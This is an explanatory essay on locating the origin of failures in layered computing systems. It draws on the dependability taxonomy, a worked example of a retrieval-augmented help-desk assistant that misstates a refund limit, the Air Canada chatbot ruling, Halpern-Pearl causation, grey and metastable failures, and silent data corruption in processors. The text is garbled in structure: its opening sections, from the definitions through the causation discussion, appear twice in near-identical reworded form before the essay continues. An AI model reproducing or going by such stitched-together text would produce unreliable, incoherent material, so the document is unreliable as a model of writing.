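# Locating the origin of failures in layered automated systems and in AI systems

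## Faults, errors, failures and what it means to locate one

Fault localisation means finding which part of a failed system, which change to it or which step in its operation contains the defect behind the failure. Programmers do it when they debug, and repair technicians and accident investigators do much the same under other names. In computing, it is hard mostly because engineers build systems in layers. Each layer offers a service to the one above it through an interface and hides how it does so. An online shop, for example, runs on a database, which runs on an operating system, which runs on processors and disks. The people who write the shop don't need to know how a disk works. But a customer who sees a wrong price sees only the top layer, and the defect may be in any layer below it.

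### From fault to failure

In everyday speech, people use "fault", "error" and "failure" almost interchangeably, but *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines them separately. A failure is an event, observable from outside the system, in which the service departs from what it should be. An error is an incorrect state inside the system, which may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, such as a wrong line of code or a damaged chip. Under this definition, someone has to judge what the cause was.

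If one cell in a memory chip no longer holds its charge, that cell is a fault, and it is dormant as long as no program uses it. When a billing program stores a price there and the cell loses one digit, the fault becomes active and the chip contains an error. The chip fails when the program reads the price back and receives the wrong number. The billing program's code is correct, but the chip's failure is an external fault for the program. This fault produces an error in the running total, and the billing service fails when the wrong total appears on the customer's invoice. Laprie names these steps in the lecture slides *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*. Activation turns a fault into an error, propagation carries the error to the interface as a failure, and causation makes that failure a fault for the next component.

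The same event is therefore a failure or a fault depending on where one draws the boundary of the system. The chip's maker records a failure, and the billing team records a fault. Parts also contain smaller parts, and Avižienis and colleagues stop dividing them when further structure can't be discerned or isn't of interest. How deep a search goes is thus partly a choice. A technician who swaps memory boards can stop at the board, but the manufacturer has to find the faulty cell.

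Many errors never become failures, because a program may overwrite a bad value before using it, or a later part may correct it (engineers call this masking). Others become failures only occasionally. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault elusive when nobody can reliably reproduce the conditions that activate it, and they think most of the faults left in large, complex software are elusive.

### Who decides that something is wrong

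An event is a failure only relative to a standard, usually a specification of what a part should do. A service can meet its specification and still be unacceptable to its users. Avižienis and colleagues count this as a failure and place the fault in the specification. They accept that some failures are therefore "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise one only after seeing what it led to.

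In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether a given output is right or wrong. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of the testing literature, gives the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. For 1900, it returns "false". This is correct because a century year is a leap year only if it divides by 400, but the tester has to learn this from a source other than the program under test. For hardware, the source may be a trusted reference unit, and for software it is generally the specification. A complete oracle is seldom necessary. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) points out that a tester needs to know only whether this test should have passed on this version of the program. It also warns that one engineer's oracle may differ from another's.

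An oracle lets people detect a failure, but finding the fault and removing it are separate tasks. Avižienis and colleagues divide the removal of faults during development into verification, diagnosis and correction, followed by a second verification to check whether the correction caused new problems. In practice, operators sometimes make a failure go away by restarting a machine or adding a workaround before anyone has learnt where it came from.

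### A wrong refund limit

Suppose a shop gives refunds for 30 days after delivery. A customer asks the help-desk assistant on the shop's website how long the refund period lasts and gets the answer "60 days."

The assistant has layers of its own. The bottom layer is the chips and the software that drives them. The model runs on these. It is a neural network that uses its weights (numbers set by training) to turn a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Another program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The outer layer is the harness, an ordinary program that takes the customer's question, searches a database of company documents and assembles the prompt, which is the text the model receives. The prompt contains the company's standing instructions, the passages from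 the search and the question. Engineers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation.

The 60 days could have come from almost any of these layers, and the customer would read the same sentence in each case. The database may hold last year's policy. The search may have fetched the rules for another country, or the standing instructions may contain an old figure. The model may have reproduced something from its training data instead of using a correct passage, an error that *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) lists as "parametric overreliance". Or the model may have given "30" a much higher probability than "60", but the code that picks the words happened to draw "60".

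A tribunal can hold a company liable for an automated system's failure without locating the fault that caused it. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, read in a chatbot's reply on Air Canada's website that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's own policy page ruled out claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded him $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy. Air Canada had given no information about what kind of program the chatbot was, and the tribunal did not need it to reach a decision. The airline's engineers needed more than that finding to stop the chatbot from repeating the error.

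Locating a failure more precisely requires a way to judge what each layer passes to the next, as well as the final reply. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) applies such checks to a small question-answering system, using the same 500 questions in 56 runs. The checks record whether the answer survived the cutting of documents into short pieces, whether the search found the right source, whether the answer reached the prompt, and whether the model then gave it. A short answer such as "South" appears in many unrelated passages, so Muthyam judged the search by whether it found the paragraph the question came from, rather than any passage containing the answer.

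With pieces of 80 tokens (words or fragments of words), 23 of the 500 questions had no recoverable answer left before the search began, compared with 3 with pieces of 140. When the system fetched five passages per question instead of two, the search found the right source more often (83% of the time, up from 73%) and the answer reached the prompt more often (80%, up from 70%). But exact answers fell from 46% to 37%, a decline that the search scores alone would not have revealed. By subtraction, at least 43% of questions had the answer in the five-passage prompt but got a reply that did not match it, compared with at least 24% for two passages. Muthyam suspects that the longer prompts overloaded the model or exceeded its length limit.

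This is one researcher's work on a small, old model, and its rates should not be applied to a current assistant. *FAIR-RAG* (2025), which describes a system that refines its search over several rounds, also found errors split between layers. It attributes 32.5% of errors to retrieval, mainly because the documents did not contain the information, and 31.0% to the model going wrong with the correct evidence in its prompt. On those figures, it would be a mistake to suspect either the model or the database by default.

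### Three questions in one

Suppose the shop's engineers do find the old policy in the database. They then know which part is defective, but they may still not know which change introduced the defect. In March the company cut its refund limit from 60 days to 30 and edited the public web page, but forgot the copy that the help desk searches. Nobody touched the database, so the stored file is identical to the one that produced correct replies in February. The defect came from the change to the policy, and comparing old and new versions of the database would not reveal it. In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, a missing action can be a fault just as a wrong one can, and there is a separate class for faults that people introduce when they reconfigure a system already in use.

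An investigator can also ask which check let the defect through. Perhaps the shop runs a nightly test that puts the refund question to the assistant and compares the reply with a stored answer, which was also still 60 days. According to the same paper, detection mechanisms fail either by raising an alarm when nothing is wrong or by raising none when something is.

"Where did it begin?" can mean any of these, and the evidence for each is in a different place: the current state of the parts, the history of changes, or the test records. The remedies differ too. Correcting the file gets the next customer the right answer, but it doesn't prevent a similar error after the next policy change or fix a test that would miss it. Two people who disagree about where a failure began may be answering different questions. Investigators call the cause at which they stop the root cause, but whether a failure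 must have only one is disputed.

### What counts as a cause

Whichever question one asks, the answer names a cause, and the usual test for a cause, which comes from the law, is whether the harm would have happened but for the act. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes this "but-for" test as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, which are claims for civil wrongs. It applies to particular events (this stale file, this wrong reply) and not to general statements such as "stale files cause wrong replies". In the assistant's case, the stale file was a cause if putting the correct policy in the database, and changing nothing else, changes the reply to 30 days. The test can pick out several causes at once. If the old file did harm only because the search also ranked it above a newer one, then correcting either the file or the ranking would have prevented the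 failure, so both are causes.

The but-for test breaks down when two faults are each sufficient to cause the failure. Suppose the database and the standing instructions in the prompt both contain the old limit of 60 days, and the model gives that figure whenever it appears in either place. Correcting only one of them doesn't change the reply, because the other still contains the old limit. By the but-for test, neither fault is a cause, which cannot be right, since they are the system's only faults.

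Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, repair the test by applying it in changed circumstances. In their example, two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, and either match alone would burn down the whole forest. They test whether the first match is a cause by supposing that the second never fell. The fire then depends on the first match. The supposition must not bring about the result by itself, so they also require that the forest still burns if the first match falls and the second does not. It does, so the first match is a cause. By the same reasoning, the second match is also a cause, and in the assistant's case the stale file and the stale instructions are each a cause.

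*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) later tightened the rule so that one may hold other facts fixed as they actually were but may not imagine them different. One can then no longer suppose the instructions were correct while testing whether the database fault was a cause. The two faults are now a cause only together, and each is part of that cause. This verdict seems to me more useful than the earlier one for anyone who has to make the repair, because it amounts to a list of what to correct together.

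## Faults, errors, failures and what it means to locate one

Fault localisation means finding which part of a failed system, which change to it or which step in its operation contains the defect behind the failure. Programmers do it when they debug, and repair technicians and accident investigators do much the same under other names. In computing, it is hard mostly because engineers build systems in layers. An online shop runs on a database, the database runs on an operating system, and the operating system runs on processors and disks. Each layer offers a service to the one above it through an interface and hides how it does so. This means the people who write the shop need not know how a disk works. But a customer who sees a wrong price sees only the top layer, and the defect may be in any of the layers below.

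### From fault to failure

In everyday speech, "fault", "error" and "failure" are almost interchangeable, but *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives each word its own meaning. A failure is an event, observable from outside the system, in which the service departs from what it should be. An error is an incorrect state inside the system, which may or may not lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, such as a wrong line of code or a damaged chip, so identifying a fault requires someone's judgment.

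Suppose one cell in a memory chip no longer holds its charge. The cell is a fault, and it stays dormant as long as no program uses it. When a billing program stores a price there, the cell corrupts the price. The fault is now active, and the chip contains an error. When the program reads the price back, the chip fails by delivering a wrong number. The billing program's code is correct, but the chip's failure is an external fault for the program. It produces an error in the running total, and the billing service fails when it puts the wrong total on the customer's invoice. *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, a set of lecture slides by Laprie, names each step in this chain. Activation turns a fault into an error, propagation carries the error to the interface as a failure, and causation makes that failure a fault for the next component.

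The same event therefore has two names, depending on where one draws the system's boundary. The chip's maker records it as a failure, and the billing team records it as a fault. Parts also contain smaller parts. Avižienis and colleagues allow the division to stop when further structure can't be discerned or isn't of interest, so how deep a search goes is partly a choice. A technician who swaps memory boards can stop at the board, while the manufacturer has to find the faulty cell.

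Many errors never become failures. A program may overwrite a bad value before using it, or a later part may correct it, which engineers call masking. Other errors become failures only occasionally. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault elusive when nobody can reliably reproduce the conditions that activate it, and they consider most of the faults left in large, complex software elusive.

### Who decides that something is wrong

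Calling an event a failure presupposes a standard, usually a specification that states what a part should do. But specifications can also have faults. A service can meet its specification exactly and still be unacceptable to its users. Avižienis and colleagues count this as a failure and place the fault in the specification. They accept that some failures are therefore "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise a failure only after seeing its consequences.

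In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether a given output is right or wrong. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of the testing literature, gives the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. For 1900 it correctly returns "false", because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, but the tester needs a source for that knowledge. For hardware the source may be a reference unit that engineers trust, and for software it is generally the specification. A complete oracle is seldom necessary. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) points out that a tester needs to know only whether this test should have passed on this version of the program. It also warns that one engineer's oracle may differ from another's.

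An oracle lets people notice that something has failed, but finding the fault and removing it are separate jobs. Avižienis and colleagues divide the removal of faults during development into verification, diagnosis and correction, followed by a second verification in case the correction has introduced new faults. In practice, operators may skip diagnosis by restarting a machine or adding a workaround, so the failure goes away but nobody learns where it came from.

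### A wrong refund limit

Suppose a shop gives refunds for 30 days after delivery. A customer asks the help-desk assistant on the shop's website how long the refund period is, and the assistant answers 60 days.

The assistant has layers of its own. The bottom layer is the chips and the software that drives them. They run the model, a neural network whose weights (numbers set by training) turn a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Another program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The outermost layer is the harness, an ordinary program that takes the customer's question, searches a database of company documents and assembles the prompt, which is the text the model receives. The prompt contains the company's standing instructions, the passages from the search and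 the question. Engineers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation.

The 60 days could have come from almost any of these layers, and the customer would read the same sentence in every case. The database may hold last year's policy. The search may have fetched the rules for another country, or the standing instructions may contain an old figure. The model may have failed to use a correct passage and reproduced something from its training data instead, an error that *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) lists as "parametric overreliance". Or the model may have given "30" by far the higher probability, but the code that picks the words happened to draw "60".

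In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy page ruled out claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had not explained what kind of program the chatbot was, and the tribunal did not need to know. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy. The tribunal could therefore settle who was liable without anyone finding the fault, but engineers who have to stop such a reply from recurring need to find it.

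Locating a failure in a layered system requires a way to judge what each layer passes to the next, as well as an oracle for the final reply. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) added such checkpoints to a small question-answering system and asked it the same 500 questions in each of 56 runs. The checkpoints recorded whether the answer survived when documents were cut into short pieces, whether the search found the right source, whether the answer reached the prompt, and whether the model then gave it. A search counted as successful only if it found the paragraph the question came from, because a short answer such as "South" turns up in many unrelated passages.

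Some questions became unanswerable before the search began. With pieces of 80 tokens (words or fragments of words), 23 of the 500 questions had no recoverable answer left, against 3 with pieces of 140. Fetching five passages per question instead of two improved the search but produced fewer exact answers, so an engineer who watched only the search scores would have missed the decline. The search found the right source for 83% of questions, up from 73%, and the answer reached the prompt for 80%, up from 70%, but exact answers fell from 46% to 37%. By subtraction, for at least 43% of questions, the five-passage prompt contained the answer but the reply did not match it, compared with at least 24% for two passages. Muthyam suspects that the longer prompts overloaded the model or ran past its length limit.

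This is one researcher's work on a small, old model, so its rates can't be assumed to hold for a current assistant. The split between layers also appears in the error analysis of *FAIR-RAG* (2025), which describes a system that refines its search over several rounds. In that analysis, 32.5% of errors came from retrieval, mainly because the documents did not contain the information, and 31.0% came from the model going wrong with the correct evidence in its prompt. These figures don't support blaming either the model or the database by default.

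### Three questions in one

Suppose the shop's engineers find the old policy in the database. They now know which part is defective, but they may still not know which change introduced the defect. In March the company cut its refund limit from 60 days to 30 and edited the public web page, but forgot to update the copy that the help desk searches. The stored file is identical to the one that produced correct replies in February, so comparing old and new versions of the database would not reveal the change that mattered, which was to the policy. Avižienis and colleagues allow for this in their scheme, where a missing action can be a fault as much as a wrong one, and where there is a separate class for faults that people introduce when they reconfigure a system already in use.

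We can also ask which check let the defect through. Perhaps the shop runs a nightly test that asks the assistant the refund question and compares the reply with a stored answer, and the stored answer was still 60 days too. Avižienis and colleagues note that detection mechanisms fail either by raising an alarm when nothing is wrong or by giving no signal when something is.

"Where did it begin?" can mean any of these, and each requires different evidence: the present state of the parts, the history of changes, or the records of testing. Each also requires a different remedy. Correcting the file gets the next customer the right answer, but it doesn't prevent the same error after the next policy change or fix a test that would miss it. Two people who disagree about where a failure began may be answering different questions. Investigators call the cause at which they stop the root cause, though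 whether a failure must have only one is disputed.

### What counts as a cause

Whichever question one asks, the answer is a cause. The usual test for a cause comes from the law and asks whether the harm would have happened but for this act. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes this "but-for" test as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, that is, claims for civil wrongs. It applies to particular events (this stale file, this wrong reply) and not to general statements such as "stale files cause wrong replies". To apply it to the assistant, one would put the correct policy in the database, leave everything else unchanged and ask again. If the reply is now 30 days, the stale file was a cause. The test can identify several causes. If the old file did harm only because the search ranked it above a newer one, correcting either the file or the ranking would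 have prevented the failure, so both are causes.

The but-for test gives the wrong result when either of two faults is enough to cause the failure. Suppose the database and the standing instructions in the prompt both contain the old limit of 60 days, and the model gives that figure whenever it appears in either place. Correcting only one of them leaves the reply at 60 days, because the other still contains the old limit. The test therefore counts neither fault as a cause, even though they are the only faults in the system.

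Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, repair the test by changing the circumstances in which it is applied. In their example, two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, and either match alone would burn down the whole forest. To find out whether the first match is a cause, they suppose that the second was never dropped, in which case the fire depends on the first. This supposition must not disturb the process being tested, so they also require that the forest still burns when only the first match is dropped. It does, so the first match is a cause. By the same reasoning, the second match is also a cause, and in the assistant's case the stale file and the stale instructions are each a cause.

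*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) later tightened the rule so that one may hold other facts fixed as they actually were but may not imagine them different. One can therefore no longer suppose the instructions were correct when testing whether the database fault was a cause. Neither fault is now a cause by itself, but the two together are, and each is part of that cause. This verdict is arguably more useful to whoever makes the repair, because it lists the faults to correct together.

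The but-for test also goes wrong when one fault takes effect before another that would have caused the same failure. Suppose the harness keeps a store of recent replies and searches the database only when the store has no matching reply. Both contain the wrong figure, "60 days". If the stored reply is deleted, the search returns the same figure, so the test again finds no cause, even though the customer received the stored reply. Halpern would hold fixed the fact that the database contributed nothing on this occasion and then remove the stored reply. The wrong answer no longer appears, so the stored reply is the cause. The stale file is a dormant fault that didn't cause this failure but will cause the next one once somebody clears the store. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), which builds on the 2015 definition, calls this pattern preemption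 and the case of two sufficient faults overdetermination.

All these verdicts are relative to a model of the situation, meaning a list of the things that could have been otherwise and how each depends on the rest. Halpern and Pearl observe that oxygen cannot be a cause of the fire if the list omits it. Likewise, even a careful inquiry cannot identify the nightly test as a cause if its list includes only the database, the search, the prompt and the model. The definition itself is also open to dispute. Halpern admits that he knows no way to show convincingly that any definition is the right one, and *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), while calling the Halpern–Pearl definitions by far the most influential, counts dozens of papers that try to improve on them.

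Halpern and Pearl's models assume that the same conditions always give the same outcome. The assistant may not meet this assumption, because the code that picks its words may draw at random. A single reply of "30 days" after somebody corrects the file could then be luck. The engineers would have to ask many times with the old file and many times with the new one, and compare how often the assistant answers "60 days".

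## How layers hide where a fault began

Muthyam could put a checkpoint after every layer of a small question-answering system and read what passed through, but engineers who run a data centre with thousands of machines can rarely do this. Each layer passes up only part of what happened inside it, and by the time anyone investigates, other layers have often corrected, delayed or altered the evidence.

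### What an interface leaves out

When the shop's harness requests the refund policy from the database, it receives either a document or an error message. The message may just be "unavailable", which a full disk, a cut cable and a crashed program would all produce. An engineer has to look below the interface to tell these causes apart. Even that may not be enough, because some faults have the same effects everywhere anyone can measure.

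A processor's interface leaves out even more, because a program that adds two numbers receives only the result, with no sign of how the chip computed it. *Veritas* (Chatzopoulos, Karystinos et al., 2025) compares how well different parts of a chip detect their own errors. Caches, which hold data close to the processor, usually have error-correcting codes, extra bits that reveal a damaged value and often allow its repair. The circuits that add and multiply usually have no such protection, because checking them would slow the processor. A lasting fault in the circuits that control the order of execution tends to crash the program, which somebody will notice, while a fault in the arithmetic circuits may produce only a wrong number.

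Engineers call it silent data corruption when a program finishes normally but its output is wrong. Meta (2022) points out that such errors leave no trace in system logs and can spread across several services before anyone detects them.

### Masking and retries

The most common way engineers mask errors is the retry, in which a program repeats a call that has failed.

Suppose the shop's search service fails 10% of calls independently, and the harness makes up to three attempts per question. A customer sees a failure only if all three attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Every question needs a first attempt, 10% need a second and 1% need a third, so the service receives 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 1.11 calls per question. The only outward signs of the 10% failure rate are one failure per thousand questions and an 11% rise in load, which could easily be mistaken for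 the traffic of a busy day.

At a failure rate of 50%, customers see 12.5% of questions fail, and the load rises to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 times its normal level. If the search service shares a database with the product catalogue, the extra calls can slow the catalogue down, so that the first alarm goes to the catalogue's engineers even though they have changed nothing.

These figures hold only if the failures are independent. If a defect rejects the same 10% of questions every time, customers see all 10% fail despite the retries, and the load rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 times normal. A failure rate that retries barely reduce therefore suggests that something about the questions themselves triggers the fault.

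Retries also multiply from layer to layer. If the harness, the search service and the database software each make three attempts, and the disk beneath them stops responding, a single question can cause 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 attempts to read the disk. Pat Helland describes a real stack of this kind in ACM Queue. The Hadoop file system depends on ZooKeeper, a coordination service, which in turn depends on DNS, the service that looks up machines' addresses. Each has its own timeouts and retries, so a delay in one can set off timeouts and failures in the others.

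Masking also causes a slower problem, which Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) describe in *Gray Failure*, based on their work on Microsoft's Azure cloud. If a system hides a failed component well enough, nobody replaces it, and broken components accumulate until there are more than the system can tolerate. An investigator who looks only for what changed just before the outage will find the last fault and miss the older ones.

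### Late symptoms and changed symptoms

An error in a defective chip can take up to billions of clock cycles to have a visible effect, according to *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025). A server processor runs a few billion cycles per second, so the delay may be only about a second, but by then the program has executed too many instructions for anyone to retrace. If the program saves the wrong value to a file, the delay lasts until somebody reads the file.

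The symptom may also change in kind as it passes up through the layers. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a few processors at Alibaba that occasionally computed wrong checksums, which are short numbers computed from data so that a program can later check it for damage. Because the checksums did not match, the application treated good data as corrupt and requested it repeatedly, so the arithmetic fault looked to operators like a slow service. In another case, the checksums failed to match because the processor's caches gave two parts of a program inconsistent copies of the same data. The symptom therefore doesn't identify the fault, and Wang and colleagues report that debugging one of these cases took weeks.

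Slowness is a particularly uninformative symptom. *Fail-slow at Scale* (2018) collects 101 reports of hardware that kept running but far below its proper speed, including processors that ran at half speed because they lacked power. Someone watching the software would see only that everything took twice as long.

Huang and colleagues describe an Azure incident in which the symptom changed several times. A storage server was nearly out of capacity, but a bug in its resource reporting hid this from the program that decides where to store data. The program kept sending data to the server until it crashed. The server then repeatedly rebooted, received more data and crashed again, until a failure detector classed it as beyond repair and took it out of service. The remaining servers had to take on its share, some of them also ran short of capacity, and the failure spread. An engineer arriving at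 this stage would find many servers crashing, although the original fault was a false report from one server.

### Grey failure

The Azure storage incident is an example of what Huang and colleagues call grey failure, which they define as a state in which at least one application using a system detects that it is unhealthy but the system's own monitoring does not. When both detect the problem, recovery can begin, but in a grey failure nothing triggers a repair while users are affected.

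The simplest case involves heartbeats, regular signals that a program sends to show it is running. If the part that sends heartbeats works but the part that handles requests is stuck, the monitor records the program as healthy while every user gets an error. In Azure, a faulty driver disconnected some virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical machine) from the network. Their heartbeats travelled by another route, through a program on the physical machine, so the monitoring system registered nothing wrong until a customer complained.

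Grey failure can also turn redundancy into a weakness. A network routes traffic around a switch that crashes, so applications usually carry on unaffected, but it keeps sending traffic through a switch that stays up and drops packets at random. Suppose a network has *n* central switches, each message takes one of them at random, and answering one request means contacting *m* servers. The chance that a particular switch carries part of the request is 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)<sup>*m*</sup>. With 20 switches and 100 servers, this is over 99%, so one bad switch can delay nearly every request. When *m* is large, adding switches lowers this chance only slightly, and it makes at least one bad switch more likely.

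Huang and colleagues suggest measuring what applications would experience, for instance by sending test messages between servers and timing the replies. They concede that no cloud provider can reproduce what every customer's program experiences, and that too many test messages could burden an already impaired system. They claim that grey failure is behind most cloud incidents based on their experience at Azure, but give no count to support this.

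### Failures that outlast their trigger

Sometimes a search finds nothing broken because the event that started the failure has ended. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson and colleagues, 2021) describes failures in which a trigger pushes a system into a bad state and the system's own behaviour keeps it there.

Retries can hide where a fault began by keeping a system overloaded after the fault is gone. Suppose a database can handle 1,000 calls a second, and the shop sends it 600 requests a second, trying each one up to three times. A network fault interrupts service for a minute, and a long queue builds up. After the network recovers, each call waits so long in the queue that the harness gives up and tries again before the answer arrives. The database now receives 3 × 600 = 1,800 calls a second and works at full speed on calls the harness has already abandoned. Customer demand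 is the same as before the fault, but the queue will shrink only if the shop cuts demand below about 333 requests a second or limits the retries. An engineer who inspects the system at this point finds a sound network and an overloaded database with no defect. The network fault caused the interruption, but the loop between the queue and the retries is sustaining it, so repairing the network again would not help.

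Facebook's engineers were unable to solve a recurring network fault in the company's data centres for more than two years. Several cables ran side by side between switches, and the switches assigned each connection to a cable by a calculation on its addresses and port numbers. This normally spread traffic evenly, but occasionally most of the active connections ended up on one cable, which dropped packets while the others stood idle. The imbalance continued after the initial congestion had cleared. Facebook's *Solving the Mystery of Link Imbalance* reports that the trigger could be a large file transfer, a hardware failure or a burst of database queries, and that the fault occurred on switches from more than one manufacturer. The engineers responded by detecting the imbalance and changing the calculation, which worked until the systems grew too large.

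The only reliable clue was that the overloaded cables always carried traffic between the databases and a set of cache servers. But the cache servers had no information about which cable a connection would use, and the switches did not choose the connections. Everyone who examined the code thought it looked correct. Network, cache and database engineers then investigated together and asked how information about the cables could reach the cache servers. They realised it could do so through timing, since a query over a congested cable came back perhaps two milliseconds late.

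Each cache server kept a pool of open connections, reused the most recently returned one first, and closed any that sat idle for 10 seconds. When someone logged in after a long absence, a server might send 50 or 100 queries to one database at once. The queries on the congested cable finished last, so their connections were returned last and reused first. The faster connections sat idle until the server closed them. This happened on hundreds of servers at the same time and unintentionally moved their traffic onto the slowest cable.

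The engineers fixed the problem by reusing the connection that had been idle longest and limiting the age of connections. To test their explanation, they switched the old rule back on and deliberately created congestion. The imbalance disappeared within seconds when they restored the new rule, and they could not provoke it while that rule was in place. This but-for test on a running system gave stronger evidence for their explanation than the absence of further trouble would have.

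Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched public incident reports from organisations of all sizes and studied 22 metastable failures in depth, showing that the pattern also occurs outside Facebook. Brooker (2021) welcomes the attention to it but objects that Bronson and colleagues overstate its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research have long known of similar problems. Prediction is useful for metastable failures because they leave no defective part to find afterwards. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, combine queueing theory, simulation and emulation to predict the conditions under which a service becomes vulnerable.

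### Boundaries between teams and suppliers

Companies usually give each layer to a different team, so a fault that crosses layers also crosses areas of responsibility. In Azure, a virtual machine runs in one group of computers and reaches its disk in another over the network. A storage or network fault can therefore crash the virtual machine, and monitoring on the computing side may attribute the crash to the computing software. Huang and colleagues describe teams blaming one another because none had clear evidence. It helped to combine many such crashes and map them onto the layout of the network and storage. This showed that crashes each team had thought were unrelated shared an overloaded storage cluster or a switch that had rebooted.

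A system can fail even when every team is right that its own part works. Saarland University's *Lecture 5 Failures*, drawing on research by Tang and colleagues (2023), covers failures caused by two services interpreting the same thing differently. If one service writes 4 March as 04/03 and another reads it as 3 April, both may pass their own tests. The fault is in the agreement between them, which may not be any team's responsibility.

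When a part comes from an outside supplier, evidence of the fault may not reach that supplier. Google sends fewer than 10% of the defective chips it finds back to their manufacturers for close analysis. Mitra and colleagues report that in 36% of those cases the manufacturer found nothing wrong, and in another 7% the chip arrived damaged. Manufacturers often can't run Google's programs for logistical, technical and legal reasons, so they repeat versions of their own tests, which the chip has already passed. When several chips fail as a group, Google may also send back healthy ones along with the bad one.

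### From missing files to one processor core

In 2021, engineers at Facebook, now Meta, described a fault that had been hidden in almost all the ways covered so far. The first sign was that files were missing from a database. The job that filled the database decompressed files and wrote out the results using Spark, a system that divides large computations among many machines. Some files never appeared in the output, and the applications that depended on them reported lost data. When the engineers reran the job, it lost files on some runs but not on others.

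The engineers turned on logging at every step and on every machine involved, which led them to a single machine. Its system logs were clean, and monitoring showed no sign of a problem. They also found the step at which the files disappeared. Before expanding a file, the program computed its size and skipped the file as empty if the size was zero. On this machine, the computation sometimes gave zero for files that had contents. The program raised no error because skipping an empty file was correct behaviour.

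They then ran the job on that machine alone. It still failed only occasionally, because the program divided its work among several threads, which the operating system moves between the processor's cores. When they restricted the work to a single thread, the failures became repeatable, occurring only on core 59 and only for certain numbers. When computing the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53, core 59 returned 0 instead of 156, though it correctly returned 142 for 1.1 to the power of 52. Other errors were less obvious, such as 32,809 for 1.1 to the power of 107, where the right answer is 26,854. A wrong size like that would not have made a file vanish and might have gone unnoticed.

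The engineers still had one more layer to examine. The program was written in Scala, whose code becomes machine instructions only while the program runs, so they had to capture the instructions the processor actually executed. They started with about 430,000 lines of assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions, and cut them to 60 lines that still produced the wrong answer on core 59. A software bug was no longer a plausible explanation in a program that short.

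As with the memory cell that corrupted a price, the programs above the faulty part worked as written. The engineers found the fault by removing what made the failure irregular in stages, first the other machines, then the other threads, and then the rest of the program. Wang and colleagues cite the case as evidence that such corruption can take months of engineering time to debug.

### How common such cores are

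Google published a similar account the same year, in which Hochschild and Turner (2021) wrote that the company had already spent "many engineer-decades" on the problem. Neither company gave an exact rate, but Google reported a few bad cores per several thousand machines, and Meta reported hundreds of bad processors among hundreds of thousands of machines.

Later studies have been more precise. Wang and colleagues tested over a million processors at Alibaba for 32 months and found that 3.61 per 10,000 caused silent corruption. Every processor design in the fleet had faulty units, at rates from 0.082 to 9.29 per 10,000, and newer designs were no better. Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 10 per 10,000 chips at Google cause silent corruption, with a range from 3.18 to 18.57 across 11 platforms. They also estimate that around 50 per 10,000 chips have a defect of some kind that the manufacturers'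 tests missed, while the industry expects 1 to 5. Google's rate for silent corruption is nearly three times Alibaba's, which is not surprising, since a company can count only the faults that its tests find.

A faulty chip may be wrong only some of the time. Mitra and colleagues tested processors from two platforms that were known to be faulty and found a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 1,200 hours. An error this rare would be hard to catch on any one machine, but a fleet with a thousand such chips, all at the median rate, would produce one about every 73 minutes. Mitra and colleagues found a similar rate in accelerator chips that train AI models.

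### What layers make easier

Layers also keep many faults from spreading. A network can route around a crashed switch because applications don't depend on any particular switch. In about half of the faulty processors that Wang and colleagues examined, only one core was bad. When a retry hides a single lost packet, the loss usually didn't need investigating.

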